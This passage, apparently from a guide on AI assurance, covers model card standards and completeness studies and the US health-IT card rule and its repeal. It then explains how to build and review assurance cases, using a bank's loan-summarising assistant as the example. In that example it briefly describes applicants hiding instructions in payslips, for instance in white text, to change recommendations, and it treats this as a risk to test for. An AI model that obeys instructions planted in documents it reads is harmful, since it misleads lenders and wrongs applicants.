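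The draft is still some way from being a standard. NIST began the project in March 2025, published an extended outline that September, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), and released the full draft in July 2026. It took comments until 16 September and describes the next revision as "possibly final", but that revision does not appear to be public as of early December. NIST will then submit the document to the US committee that works on AI standards with ISO and IEC. The committee may propose it as an international project, but other countries' representatives would have to accept it and could change it. Use of any resulting standard would be voluntary. A bank could claim that its card conforms to the templates, but this would mainly concern the card's form, and an auditor would still have to check whether the entries were true.

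### How complete are published cards?

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) collected the cards for all 55,280 models on the site on 4 July 2022. After the researchers removed empty cards, 21,902 were left, so about 60% of the models had no usable documentation. For datasets the share was about 72%. The researchers read a random sample of 378 model cards and found that developers seldom documented items such as metrics, caveats and recommendations.

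Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards from the same site. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate increase in downloads. Better documentation may therefore attract some users, but developers' incentive to provide it looks weak.

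More recent cards seem fuller, though still uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards under eleven headings. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability (how someone could understand why the model produces its outputs). The sample is small and the headings differ from those of the earlier studies, so the figures do not establish a trend. The bank most needs to know where a model should not be used, and the figures suggest that developers document this less readily than what they already know from building the model.

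Hugging Face hosts many models by students and hobbyists, whose cards may be a poor guide to those of commercial vendors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes in the indicators used and the companies covered. The more useful finding for an auditor is that companies tended to publish the results of capability and risk tests but disclosed much less about their methods, third-party involvement, whether others could reproduce the results, and how far the test data overlapped with the training data. A model that saw the test questions in training can score well without being better at the task.

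The five scored companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle of the index. Its compilers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent. This is an interpretation of the scores, but it fits a market where buyers rarely reject a leading model for thin documentation.

All these studies measure what developers disclose, not whether it is true, so a card with an invented accuracy figure would count as having an evaluation section. The studies give an auditor good reason to expect gaps in a card, but they don't estimate how often a completed entry is wrong.

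### The American health rule that required cards

The clearest case of a government requiring model cards and then changing its mind is in US health care. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. According to the Federal Register (2025), the certification criteria had included showing clinicians the source of the software's advice since 2012.

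The HTI-1 rule extended this to predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. From January 2025, certified software that supplied such a tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the developer, the source of funding, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, all in plain language. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from Duke University's health innovation institute (DIHI), offered a short label for the attributes. The institute had created the first version for its own sepsis model.

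In December 2025, ONC published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), a proposed rule that would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The final rule, published in October 2026, removes the source attributes for predictive tools, the duty to keep those attributes up to date and the risk management requirements, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). GAO, Congress's audit office, gives 28 December 2026 as the general effective date in its review, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, so the requirements remain in the regulations for a few more weeks.

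Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for removing the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams.

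The critics have the stronger argument. A doctor on a night shift has no time to read about training data, but the committee deciding whether to buy the tool does. Low use at the bedside is therefore poor evidence that the cards were useless, although the critics do not appear to have measured committees' use of them either. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review. Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get them.

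### Short public cards or full confidential files?

A public model card lets buyers compare products before signing a contract, and people without a contract can read it too. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes that, in practice, cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. A refused applicant, for example, would learn little from an upper bound on the rate of serious errors. Publishing a card may also improve the work behind it, because staff often behave differently when they expect outsiders to see their decisions, as Amironesei and Dunietz observe.

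A public model card cannot contain everything an auditor needs. The loan assistant's test files hold applicants' payslips. Its full prompt and the results of attack tests would help someone trying to manipulate it, and the vendor's technical details may be trade secrets. Amironesei and Dunietz expect internal records to be more thorough than public ones and to provide material for separate public, business partner and regulator versions.

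When files are confidential, outsiders may not learn of problems recorded in them. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. A model card written before launch could not have included these figures, and the programme did not release them voluntarily.

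The sensible arrangement is to keep one full technical file and extract the public model card from it, citing the record that supports each statement on the card. The references can be public even when the records are not. Someone with access to the full file, such as an internal auditor, should then check that the card includes the worst results.

### What an auditor can do with a card

An auditor should treat each statement on a model card as a claim and ask for the record behind it. The loan assistant's card records serious errors in 12 of 3,000 summaries. The auditor would ask how the testers drew the sample, then recount the errors from the reviewers' grades. The auditor would also ask for a log of every test run, including any that the assistant failed.

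Some claims on the card need evidence from the system itself. To verify that the assistant has no tools, the auditor should check the live system's configuration instead of accepting another document. To test the claim that officers make the decisions, the auditor could use the system's logs to see how often officers open the documents and how often they reject a recommendation. If officers follow the recommendation in 99.9% of cases and spend 20 seconds on each, the entry on the card is misleading, even though officers formally make the decisions.

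The auditor will not have time to trace everything and should start with the statements the approval committee relied on. If the committee accepted the risk of omitted debts because officers caught 34 of 40 in a trial, the auditor should examine that trial more closely than the licence details. If the bank copied a figure from the vendor's card and cannot obtain the underlying test, the auditor should treat the figure as unsupported and ask whether the approval would stand without it.

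Tracing the card's statements cannot reveal what it omits, so the auditor also has to check the card against the risk register, test reports and complaints. For the loan assistant, this would expose two gaps. The register should include the risk that recommendations are harsher for some ethnic groups and the risk that an applicant hides instructions in a payslip. The card has no results from a disparity test, and it mentions the filter for hidden text but doesn't record whether anyone has tried to get past it. The auditor would ask whether the bank ran those tests, what the results were and who decided to leave them off the card.

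## How is an assurance case built?

In an assurance case, the bank explains why its risk register, test reports and technical file together justify going live. None of those records contains that explanation. The bank states a claim about the loan assistant and sets out the reasoning and evidence for it, so that a reader who disagrees can identify the step they reject.

### From oil platforms to arguments

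Assurance cases come from industries where one failure can kill many people. In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case showing how it had identified and controlled its major hazards. Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. Operators had previously been required mainly to follow detailed rules, and now they also had to explain why their own platforms were safe enough.

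The form of the argument owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that formal logic, with only premises and conclusions, describes poorly how people justify claims in practice. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, from the British defence ministry's laboratory, defines the six parts he proposed instead. Applied to the accuracy test on the bank's model card, they are:

- *Claim*: fewer than 1% of the assistant's summaries will contain a serious error.
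- *Data*: testers found serious errors in 12 of 3,000 summaries.
- *Warrant*, the reason the data support the claim: a random sample of past applications is a fair guide to similar ones in future.
- *Backing*, the support for the warrant: statistical theory, and the bank's record of how it drew the sample.
- *Qualifier*, the strength of the conclusion: 95% confidence.
- *Rebuttal*, the circumstances that would set the warrant aside: the bank starts to attract a different kind of applicant.

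People who disagree about a test result often accept the data but dispute the warrant, the reasoning that connects the data to the claim. A test report rarely states its warrant, so the disagreement can stay hidden until something goes wrong.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British safety consultancy Adelard developed the simpler of the two common notations, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. In CAE, a *claim* is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an *argument* describes the approach taken to support the claim, and *evidence* is a reference to a document or result. The argument is optional where the intended readers will find it obvious, but a claim with nothing supporting it is an assumption.

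Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, describe five standard steps, or blocks, derived from a study of real safety cases. The loan assistant's case needs all of them:

- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as "fit for use" into claims about errors, officers and fairness.
- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, so "few errors" becomes "serious errors in fewer than 1% of summaries".
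- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. The bank tested one configuration and will run another, and has to show that they match.
- *Calculation or proof* derives a value, such as the estimate of six unaffordable loans a year.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects the lowest claims to the records.

Each block should also have a *side claim*, which states why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that outlines often omit side claims to save space, but say a real case would need to state and justify them. Side claims matter because a case can have good evidence for every claim and still fail if those claims are not enough to establish the conclusion.

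### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents an argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York created it in the early 1990s, borrowing heavily from Toulmin. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, defines six main elements.

| Element | Drawn as | What it holds | For the loan assistant |
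|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "Fewer than 1% of summaries contain a serious error" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support a higher one | "Argue over each serious risk in the register" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The accuracy test report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the meaning or scope | The bank's definition of a serious error |
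| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | "Applications in 2027 will resemble those of 2026" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author chose a goal or strategy | "Officers' own summaries contain serious errors in 2% of files" |

Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run from the goal to its context, assumptions and justifications. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, but a context or assumption also applies to everything beneath that element, so a doubtful assumption near the top can weaken the whole case.

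The arrows may not form a loop. This rules out an easy mistake with the loan assistant, which is to accept inaccurate summaries because officers check them while also accepting light checks because the summaries are accurate.

A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed. Since 2021 the notation has also included a dashed arrow for a challenge to any part of the argument, and a cross for a part that a challenge has defeated. Readers can therefore see open doubts alongside the claims. The SCSC stresses that drawing an argument this way does not make it true.

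The choice between GSN and CAE matters less than their supporters sometimes suggest. GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, while CAE has fewer symbols to learn and stricter building blocks. A credit risk committee may prefer an indented outline to either, which the international standard permits.

### What ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets out the structure and terms of an assurance case. A conforming case has three parts: a claim with its supporting argument, a set of evidence items, and a report that introduces the case to readers. The case is incomplete if any part of the argument is still a placeholder. Whoever prepares the case must also show how its terms correspond to those of the standard, and keep records showing that the case meets the standard's requirements.

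Each evidence item has four fields. For the accuracy test, the *artefact* is the signed report. The *scope* is consumer loan applications from 2026, run through model version 4.1 and prompt version 12. The *uncertainty* includes the upper bound of about 0.65% and any doubt about the people who graded the summaries. The *assumptions* include that the reviewers could recognise a serious error. Filling in these fields makes it harder to reuse the result for a later model or a different kind of loan.

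The standard defines an assurance case as providing a "convincing and sound" argument. In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion must follow from them. A test on a sample cannot prove that an error rate is below 1%, so a case for an AI system can meet this definition only if its claims include their uncertainty, for example by giving a confidence level. The standard sets no requirements for the quality of a case's contents, so a bank that reports conformity with 15026-2 has shown only that its case has the right parts. A reader still has to judge whether the argument is good.

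### Building the loan assistant's case

The SCSC recommends a six-step method from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York. The person building the case states a goal, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, explains the basis for that strategy, and writes the lower goals that follow. They repeat these five steps for each lower goal until it is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The sixth step is to cite that evidence.

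The bank's top claim should name the version of the loan assistant, its use, its users and the period, because a change in any of them could make the claim false. No evidence could settle a claim as broad as "the loan assistant is safe". The bank must also define "fit", which it does through the five claims beneath the top claim. In the outline below, the figures for errors, officers and disparities come from the tests already described, and the other details are invented.

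- *Top claim*: until 1 September 2027, the loan assistant (model version 4.1, prompt version 12) is fit to summarise consumer loan applications and recommend approve, refer or decline to the bank's trained credit officers, who decide.
  - *Argument*: the assistant is fit for this use if claims 1 to 5 are true.
  - *Side claim*: together, the five claims cover every serious risk in the register.
  - *Claim 1, serious errors*: fewer than 1% of summaries contain a serious error.
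    - *Argument*: the error rate in a random sample of recent applications is a fair guide to the rate in use.
    - *Evidence*: serious errors in 12 of 3,000 summaries, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.65%.
    - *Assumption*: applications up to September will resemble those of 2026.
    - *Defeater*: in a separate test, the summary left out 18 of 200 debts that appear only in bank statements. The error rate could rise if more applicants have such debts.
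  - *Claim 2, officers' checks*: omitted debts lead officers to approve no more than ten unaffordable loans a year.
    - *Argument*: multiply the number of omissions by the share that officers miss and the share that hide an unaffordable loan.
    - *Evidence*: 10 omissions in 5,000 applications; officers caught 34 of 40 planted omissions; an estimate of 6 loans a year, with a range of 3 to 12.
    - *Assumption*: one omission in five hides an unaffordable loan.
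    - *Defeater*: the planted omissions may have been easier to spot than the assistant's own.
  - *Claim 3, disparities*: an applicant's apparent ethnicity does not affect the recommendation.
    - *Argument*: if two applications differ only in details that suggest ethnicity, a consistent difference in the recommendations must come from those details.
    - *Evidence*: a matched test of 1,000 pairs.
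    - *Assumption*: the changed details suggest ethnicity and nothing else that bears on the loan.
    - *Defeater*: the recommendation was harsher for the applicant from group B in 22 pairs and for the applicant from group A in 8.
  - *Claim 4, data protection*: the vendor uses applicants' data only to run the assistant, and deletes it within 30 days.
    - *Argument*: the contract sets these limits, and the bank has checked that the vendor keeps to them.
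    - *Evidence*: the contract, the data protection impact assessment, and a check in which the vendor searched for 20 invented applications after 35 days and found none.
    - *Assumption*: the vendor's subcontractors follow the same terms.
    - *Defeater*: the vendor's engineers may keep copies of failed requests, which the search would not have found.
  - *Claim 5, change control*: no new model, prompt or officer's screen goes live before the bank has retested the assistant.
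    - *Argument*: the bank controls its own prompt and software, and the contract requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model.
    - *Evidence*: the release procedure, the hash of the approved prompt, and the notice clause.
    - *Assumption*: the name "version 4.1" always refers to the same model.
    - *Defeater*: the vendor could change the model without changing its name.

On this evidence, the bank should not launch. The matched test contradicts claim 3, and accuracy under claim 1 cannot make up for that because the top claim needs all five. A busy reader could overlook the lack of a disparity result in the bank's model card, but the missing support is easy to see in the assurance case.

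The side claim at the top does not hold either, because the register includes the risk that an applicant hides an instruction in a payslip, and none of the five claims covers it. The bank needs a sixth claim about attacks, with its own tests.

When the evidence does not support a claim, SCSC advise the author to look for more evidence and, if that fails, to weaken the claim and recheck every claim above it. The bank could rewrite claim 3 to say that apparent ethnicity makes the recommendation harsher for group B in a net 14 applications per 1,000. The new claim would be accurate, but it would not support a top claim that the assistant is fit for use.

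Changing the system would be better. The bank's software could remove names and similar details before the model reads the documents. But this would also change the configuration that the other tests covered. Without names, the model might confuse two people who share a joint account, so the bank would have to repeat the accuracy test as well as the disparity test. The new disparity test would also need to vary the address and employer, which the software would leave in place.

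Claim 2 is also weaker than it looks because its range extends past the limit of ten. The evidence therefore does not support an approval with no end date. The committee accepted that doubt for only six months, so the top claim expires in September.

A bank that already has many test reports can start from the evidence and work upwards, which SCSC's guidance allows. This can rescue a project that has collected reports without explaining what they are meant to show, but people who work this way tend to write claims that fit the tests they already have. Working down from the top claim reveals the missing test for hidden instructions.

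Language models can also draft cases. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, generated safety cases in GSN. A draft could save the bank time on layout and wording, but someone who knows the tests would still have to check that each report supports the claim above it.

### Finding the defeaters

The defeaters in the outline attack different parts of the argument, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, like the 22 and 8 harsher recommendations under claim 3. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, as easy planted omissions would be for claim 2. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the evidence may not support the claim even if it is accurate. Under claim 1, the 12 errors in 3,000 summaries may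 be an accurate count for 2026 but a poor guide to next summer's error rate.

The type of defeater affects what the bank should do. The doubt about claim 1 concerns a change in applicants, so the bank could monitor how many applicants have debts that appear only in their bank statements. More test cases from 2026 would not help. The assistant missed 9% of such debts in the test. If one applicant in ten had one, this fault alone would affect about 0.9% of summaries, close to the 1% limit.

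Authors have trouble finding the faults in their own argument. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops on their templates, where defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters. They also suggest writing a *counter-case*, which tries to refute the claim. For the loan assistant, the model risk team could spend a day using the same test reports to argue that the system is unfit.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous cases, adds two useful rules. A finished case should record the defeaters its authors have answered, so that a later reader can see which doubts they considered. Evidence should also help to distinguish the claim from its opposite. A record that every officer attended training doesn't do this for claim 2, because the bank would have the same record whether or not officers caught the omissions. The trial with planted omissions does, because careless officers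 would have produced a different result.

### Kinds of argument for AI systems

Traditional safety cases rely on a stable design and a list of known ways it can fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 112 studies, argues that AI systems often lack both. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and a vendor may change the model without the user's consent. The review sets out four patterns of argument for such systems, and a single case can combine them.

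*Comparison with the present process* suits tasks with no agreed right answer, such as writing a summary. The claim is that the new system is not worse than the process it replaces by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Lee, Zhu and colleagues tried the pattern on a tool that scores government tenders. For the bank, the fair comparison is between officers' decisions with and without the assistant, rather than between the assistant's rate of serious errors (0.4%) and the rate in officers' own summaries (2%). The argument also depends on the present process being acceptable. If officers already treat one group unfairly, an assistant that is no worse will continue the unfairness.

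*Thresholds* support a claim that a measured risk is below a set limit, as in claims 1 and 2. The author should explain who chose the limit and why, and include the uncertainty of the estimate. If there are several limits, the author has to decide beforehand how they combine. Otherwise, the bank could average a good accuracy result with a bad disparity result and report an acceptable overall score.

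*Discovery through testing* is for risks that nobody could list in advance. Testers look for failures, investigate the cause of each one, fix it and test again. This pattern suits the missing sixth claim. Suppose testers find that white text in a payslip can change a recommendation. The bank would show that its software now removes hidden text, that new variants of the attack fail, and that testers will keep looking. The explanation of the cause matters most, because if the model follows any instruction in a document, removing hidden text will not stop an instruction printed in ordinary black type.

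The *continuous change* pattern supports a claim that the system remains acceptable after a particular update. The evidence includes a comparison of the old and new versions, a way to restore the old one, and performance measures with limits that trigger action. In the review, no more than a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after launch, so a bank will find few worked examples to copy. For the loan assistant, this pattern would extend claim 5 from a promise to retest into an argument about what the retest must show.

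### AMLAS, for machine-learning components

The most detailed published method for building such a case comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages that run alongside development:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the machine-learning component must meet.
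2. Translate them into requirements that developers can build and test against.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN argument template, and the six completed arguments together form the component's safety case. Developers can return to an earlier stage if they find a problem later.

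The second stage is often the hardest. In one of the guidance's examples, a car must detect pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The model draws boxes on an image, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The bank must similarly turn "officers can rely on the summary" into "every debt in the bureau report appears in the summary". In both cases, someone has to argue that meeting the narrow requirement also meets the broad one.

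AMLAS takes considerable work. It produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system for cars.

A bank that buys its model can follow only part of AMLAS, because the vendor handles the third and fourth stages. AMLAS also concentrates on models that developers train beforehand on labelled examples, usually to sort things into categories, whereas the loan assistant writes open-ended text. But the first two stages and the last two suit the bank well. They include deciding how much to rely on other safeguards, so the panel of bureau debts could justify a less strict requirement for the summary. AMLAS warns that people may trust automated output too readily, and the bank should allow for this before counting officers as a safeguard.

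An AMLAS case also covers only the component. It assumes that the requirements set by the wider system are correct, which the system's own safety case must support. A vendor could therefore give the bank a flawless case for its model that does not address whether credit officers will notice an omitted mortgage.

### The Information Commissioner's guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends assurance cases for a different purpose, to organise explanations of AI systems. The recommendation is in *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, which is under review because of a change in the law. Such a case starts from broad goals, such as fairness, responsibility, and safety and performance. Its author then claims specific properties under each goal and supports them with arguments and evidence from the project. For fairness, one claim might be that the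 outcome the system predicts does not reflect existing discrimination.

This starting point encourages a bank to consider applicants from the outset. A case built only from a register of the bank's losses might omit claim 3. The guidance also suggests preparing versions of the case for different readers. A refused applicant could receive a plain summary of how the bank checks recommendations, while an auditor could see the full argument and the confidential test files.

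The ICO also sees a use for assurance cases in procurement. A vendor could supply its case before the sale so that the bank could check whether the claims match its needs. This would be more informative than a general promise of accuracy, but the bank would still have to write the parts about its own prompt, officers and applicants.

### Where a case is required, and how it differs from a checklist

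Britain requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations and nuclear sites, and its defence ministry requires them from many suppliers by contract. The Building Safety Act 2022 also requires those responsible for high-rise residential buildings in England to prepare a safety case report. The two NHS standards described earlier require safety cases for health IT in England, which is the main example close to the loan assistant. Britain's railways, however, replaced safety cases with a system of safety certificates in 2006.

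An assurance case is optional for a bank's AI system. Neither the EU AI Act nor the bank supervisors' guidance described earlier calls for a structured argument. The ICO's guidance and AMLAS are voluntary. OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026 as part of its own procedures for managing the risks of its most capable models.

Most banks will therefore choose between an assurance case and a checklist. A checklist might include an item on whether the bank has tested for disparities between customer groups. The loan assistant would pass this item because the bank ran the test, even though the test found that the recommendations were harsher for group B. In the assurance case, claim 3 fails on the same evidence because it depends on the test's result.

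A completed checklist contains an unstated argument that the system follows a framework and that no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. Lee, Zhu and colleagues call this a *guideline-based* argument. The second claim is the one that needs defending. It may be reasonable for office wiring, where engineers have decades of experience with the same hazards, but it is much harder to defend for a language model that recommends whether people should get loans.

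Checklists are still useful because they are quick, remind people of routine steps, and make it easy to compare many systems. The bank could use one to confirm that every release has a signed test report and a recorded prompt hash, and cite the completed list as evidence for claim 5. For a low-risk tool, such as one that formats internal meeting notes, a checklist may be enough. The loan assistant warrants a full case because a mistake can harm an applicant for years, and because approving the assistant requires someone to weigh several uncertain results together.

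## When does an assurance case justify confidence, and when does it mislead?

An assurance case can look complete and still give a committee false confidence. Readers who find a claim, an argument and a test report in the expected places may not check whether the report supports the claim. That check is the reviewer's main job, and reviewers can get good practice at it from a published case for a government AI system.

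### Reviewing a published case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues tried their comparison pattern on a government tender tool and published an assurance case for it. Two people used to score each bid independently, then settle their differences by discussion or with a third person. In the pilot, a system using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o replaced one of the two scorers. The case's top claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

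The evidence comes from 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency was 2.8% when the AI system worked with a person and 3.0% when two people worked together. Lee, Zhu and colleagues report with 95% confidence that inconsistency under the new process stayed below a 5% limit, and conclude that the government can safely adopt it.

The paper does not define what the 2.8% counts, and the result depends on it, so a reviewer should ask about this first. The figure cannot be the share of the 200 tenders on which the reviewers disagreed, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which is not a whole number.

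| What the rate might count | Example | Does it meet the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders with a disagreement, if the 2.8% contains a slip | 5 or 6 of 200 | Narrowly misses: the 95% upper bound is about 5.2% or 5.8% |
| Individual scores that differ | 28 of 1,000, if each tender has five scores | Probably: the bound is about 3.8%, but higher if disagreements cluster in a few tenders |
| The average gap between two scores | 2.8 points on a 100-point scale | Impossible to tell without the spread of the gaps |

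In the paper, inconsistency between the two people "averaged" 3.0%, which slightly favours the last reading. An average can hide serious disagreements. If the two people agreed exactly on 190 tenders and differed by 56 points on the other ten, the average gap would be only 2.8 points.

A trial with five disagreements in 200 tenders could also pass or fail depending on how the limit is calculated. Lee, Zhu and colleagues used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. With so few disagreements, a simple bootstrap gives a limit that is too low, about 4.5% in this case. A trial of 400 tenders with 11 disagreements would have passed under the stricter method too.

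The paper also uses Δ for both the difference between the new process and the old (−0.2 percentage points) in the comparison pattern and the new process's rate of inconsistency (2.8%) in the account of the test. A rate below 5% does not show that the new process is no worse than the old one. If the 5% is instead the largest acceptable difference, the new process could be inconsistent 8% of the time, more than two and a half times the human rate, and still pass. The paper gives no reason for choosing 5%.

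The figures also don't support the paper's conclusion that the new process is "slightly better". A gap of 0.2 points in 200 tenders is less than half a tender. If the rates count tenders and the two sets of results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 points, so either process could be the more consistent one.

Even a precise measure of agreement would not establish that the scores were right, because two reviewers can agree perfectly when both overlook a missing insurance certificate. Training the model on past scores would have inflated its agreement with people, and the developers avoided this. But they wrote the synthetic tenders from historical scoring rubrics, and real bids may be longer, less orderly and written to persuade.

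The trial may also differ from everyday use. The paper describes independent assessments in the trial, but in use the AI system gives its scores and justifications to the remaining human reviewer. If that person reads them before making their own assessment, they could disagree with the AI less often without making better decisions. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a design for a document evaluation tool, requires reviewers to finish their own assessment before they see the AI's.

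Finally, the top claim is much broader than the evidence. The paper defines risk as having nine dimensions, including security, privacy and fairness, but its argument gives a figure only for consistency. The figures support a narrower claim, that replacing one person with GPT-4o did not make the reviewers much less consistent on 200 synthetic tenders. That could justify a trial on live tenders with both human reviewers still in place. The paper presents the case mainly to illustrate a method, and the underlying reports may fill some of the gaps, but a committee should not approve the system on the published argument.

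### Nimrod and "paper safety"

The best-known example of a misleading case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), severely criticised the aircraft's safety case. In a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave wrote that the case took nearly four years, cost over £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

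Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The aircraft's manufacturers wrote it without involving the crews and engineers who operated the Nimrod, few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or lacked proper controls. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started.

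A bank could easily repeat this pattern. The vendor or a consultancy writes the loan assistant's case, the credit officers never see it, and the committee approves it after a presentation because lending has gone well for years. An audit might not catch the problem. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A witness at Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash made the same complaint, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

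Diagrams can make an assurance case more misleading. Haddon-Cave had seen charts in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also cited a trap described by Tim Kelly, whose six-step method the bank used for its own case. In this trap, the claim at the top of the diagram is that the organisation has acceptably mitigated every hazard, but readers who follow the reference to the hazard log find that the mitigation is less straightforward.

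As recently as November 2025, a review of British nuclear regulation described a sector preoccupied with paperwork at the expense of real safety, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*.

The Nimrod crash shows how a safety case can do harm by persuading people that someone has already dealt with the danger. The crash inquiry cannot show how often this happens, because it started from a failure. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators a major role.

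### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more general objection, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her main concern as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. Someone whose task is to show that the loan assistant is fit will naturally design tests it is likely to pass.

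Leveson has also suggested that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should be acting as adversaries. In the 2014 mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin asked why, if so, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, but it assumes that they don't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) takes the opposite view and cites research suggesting that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

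Defenders reply that a possible bias does not show that safety cases fail. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson argues that Leveson's paper contains useful reminders of the limits of safety cases but does not show that they are ineffective, and that it gives too much space to Nimrod. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common objections, such as the belief that people write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk.

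The objection is strongest when the same team writes and judges the case. It is a weaker reason to abandon structured arguments, because a manager who wants to launch can fill in a checklist just as selectively.

### Faulty reasoning in real cases

Bias is hard to observe directly, but a reader can look for its effects in the argument. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) had two reviewers read three published safety cases and mark faulty reasoning.

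| Case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim. For example, the argument that the design of flight crew training was valid had four premises, but three of them established only that someone had specified parts of the training.

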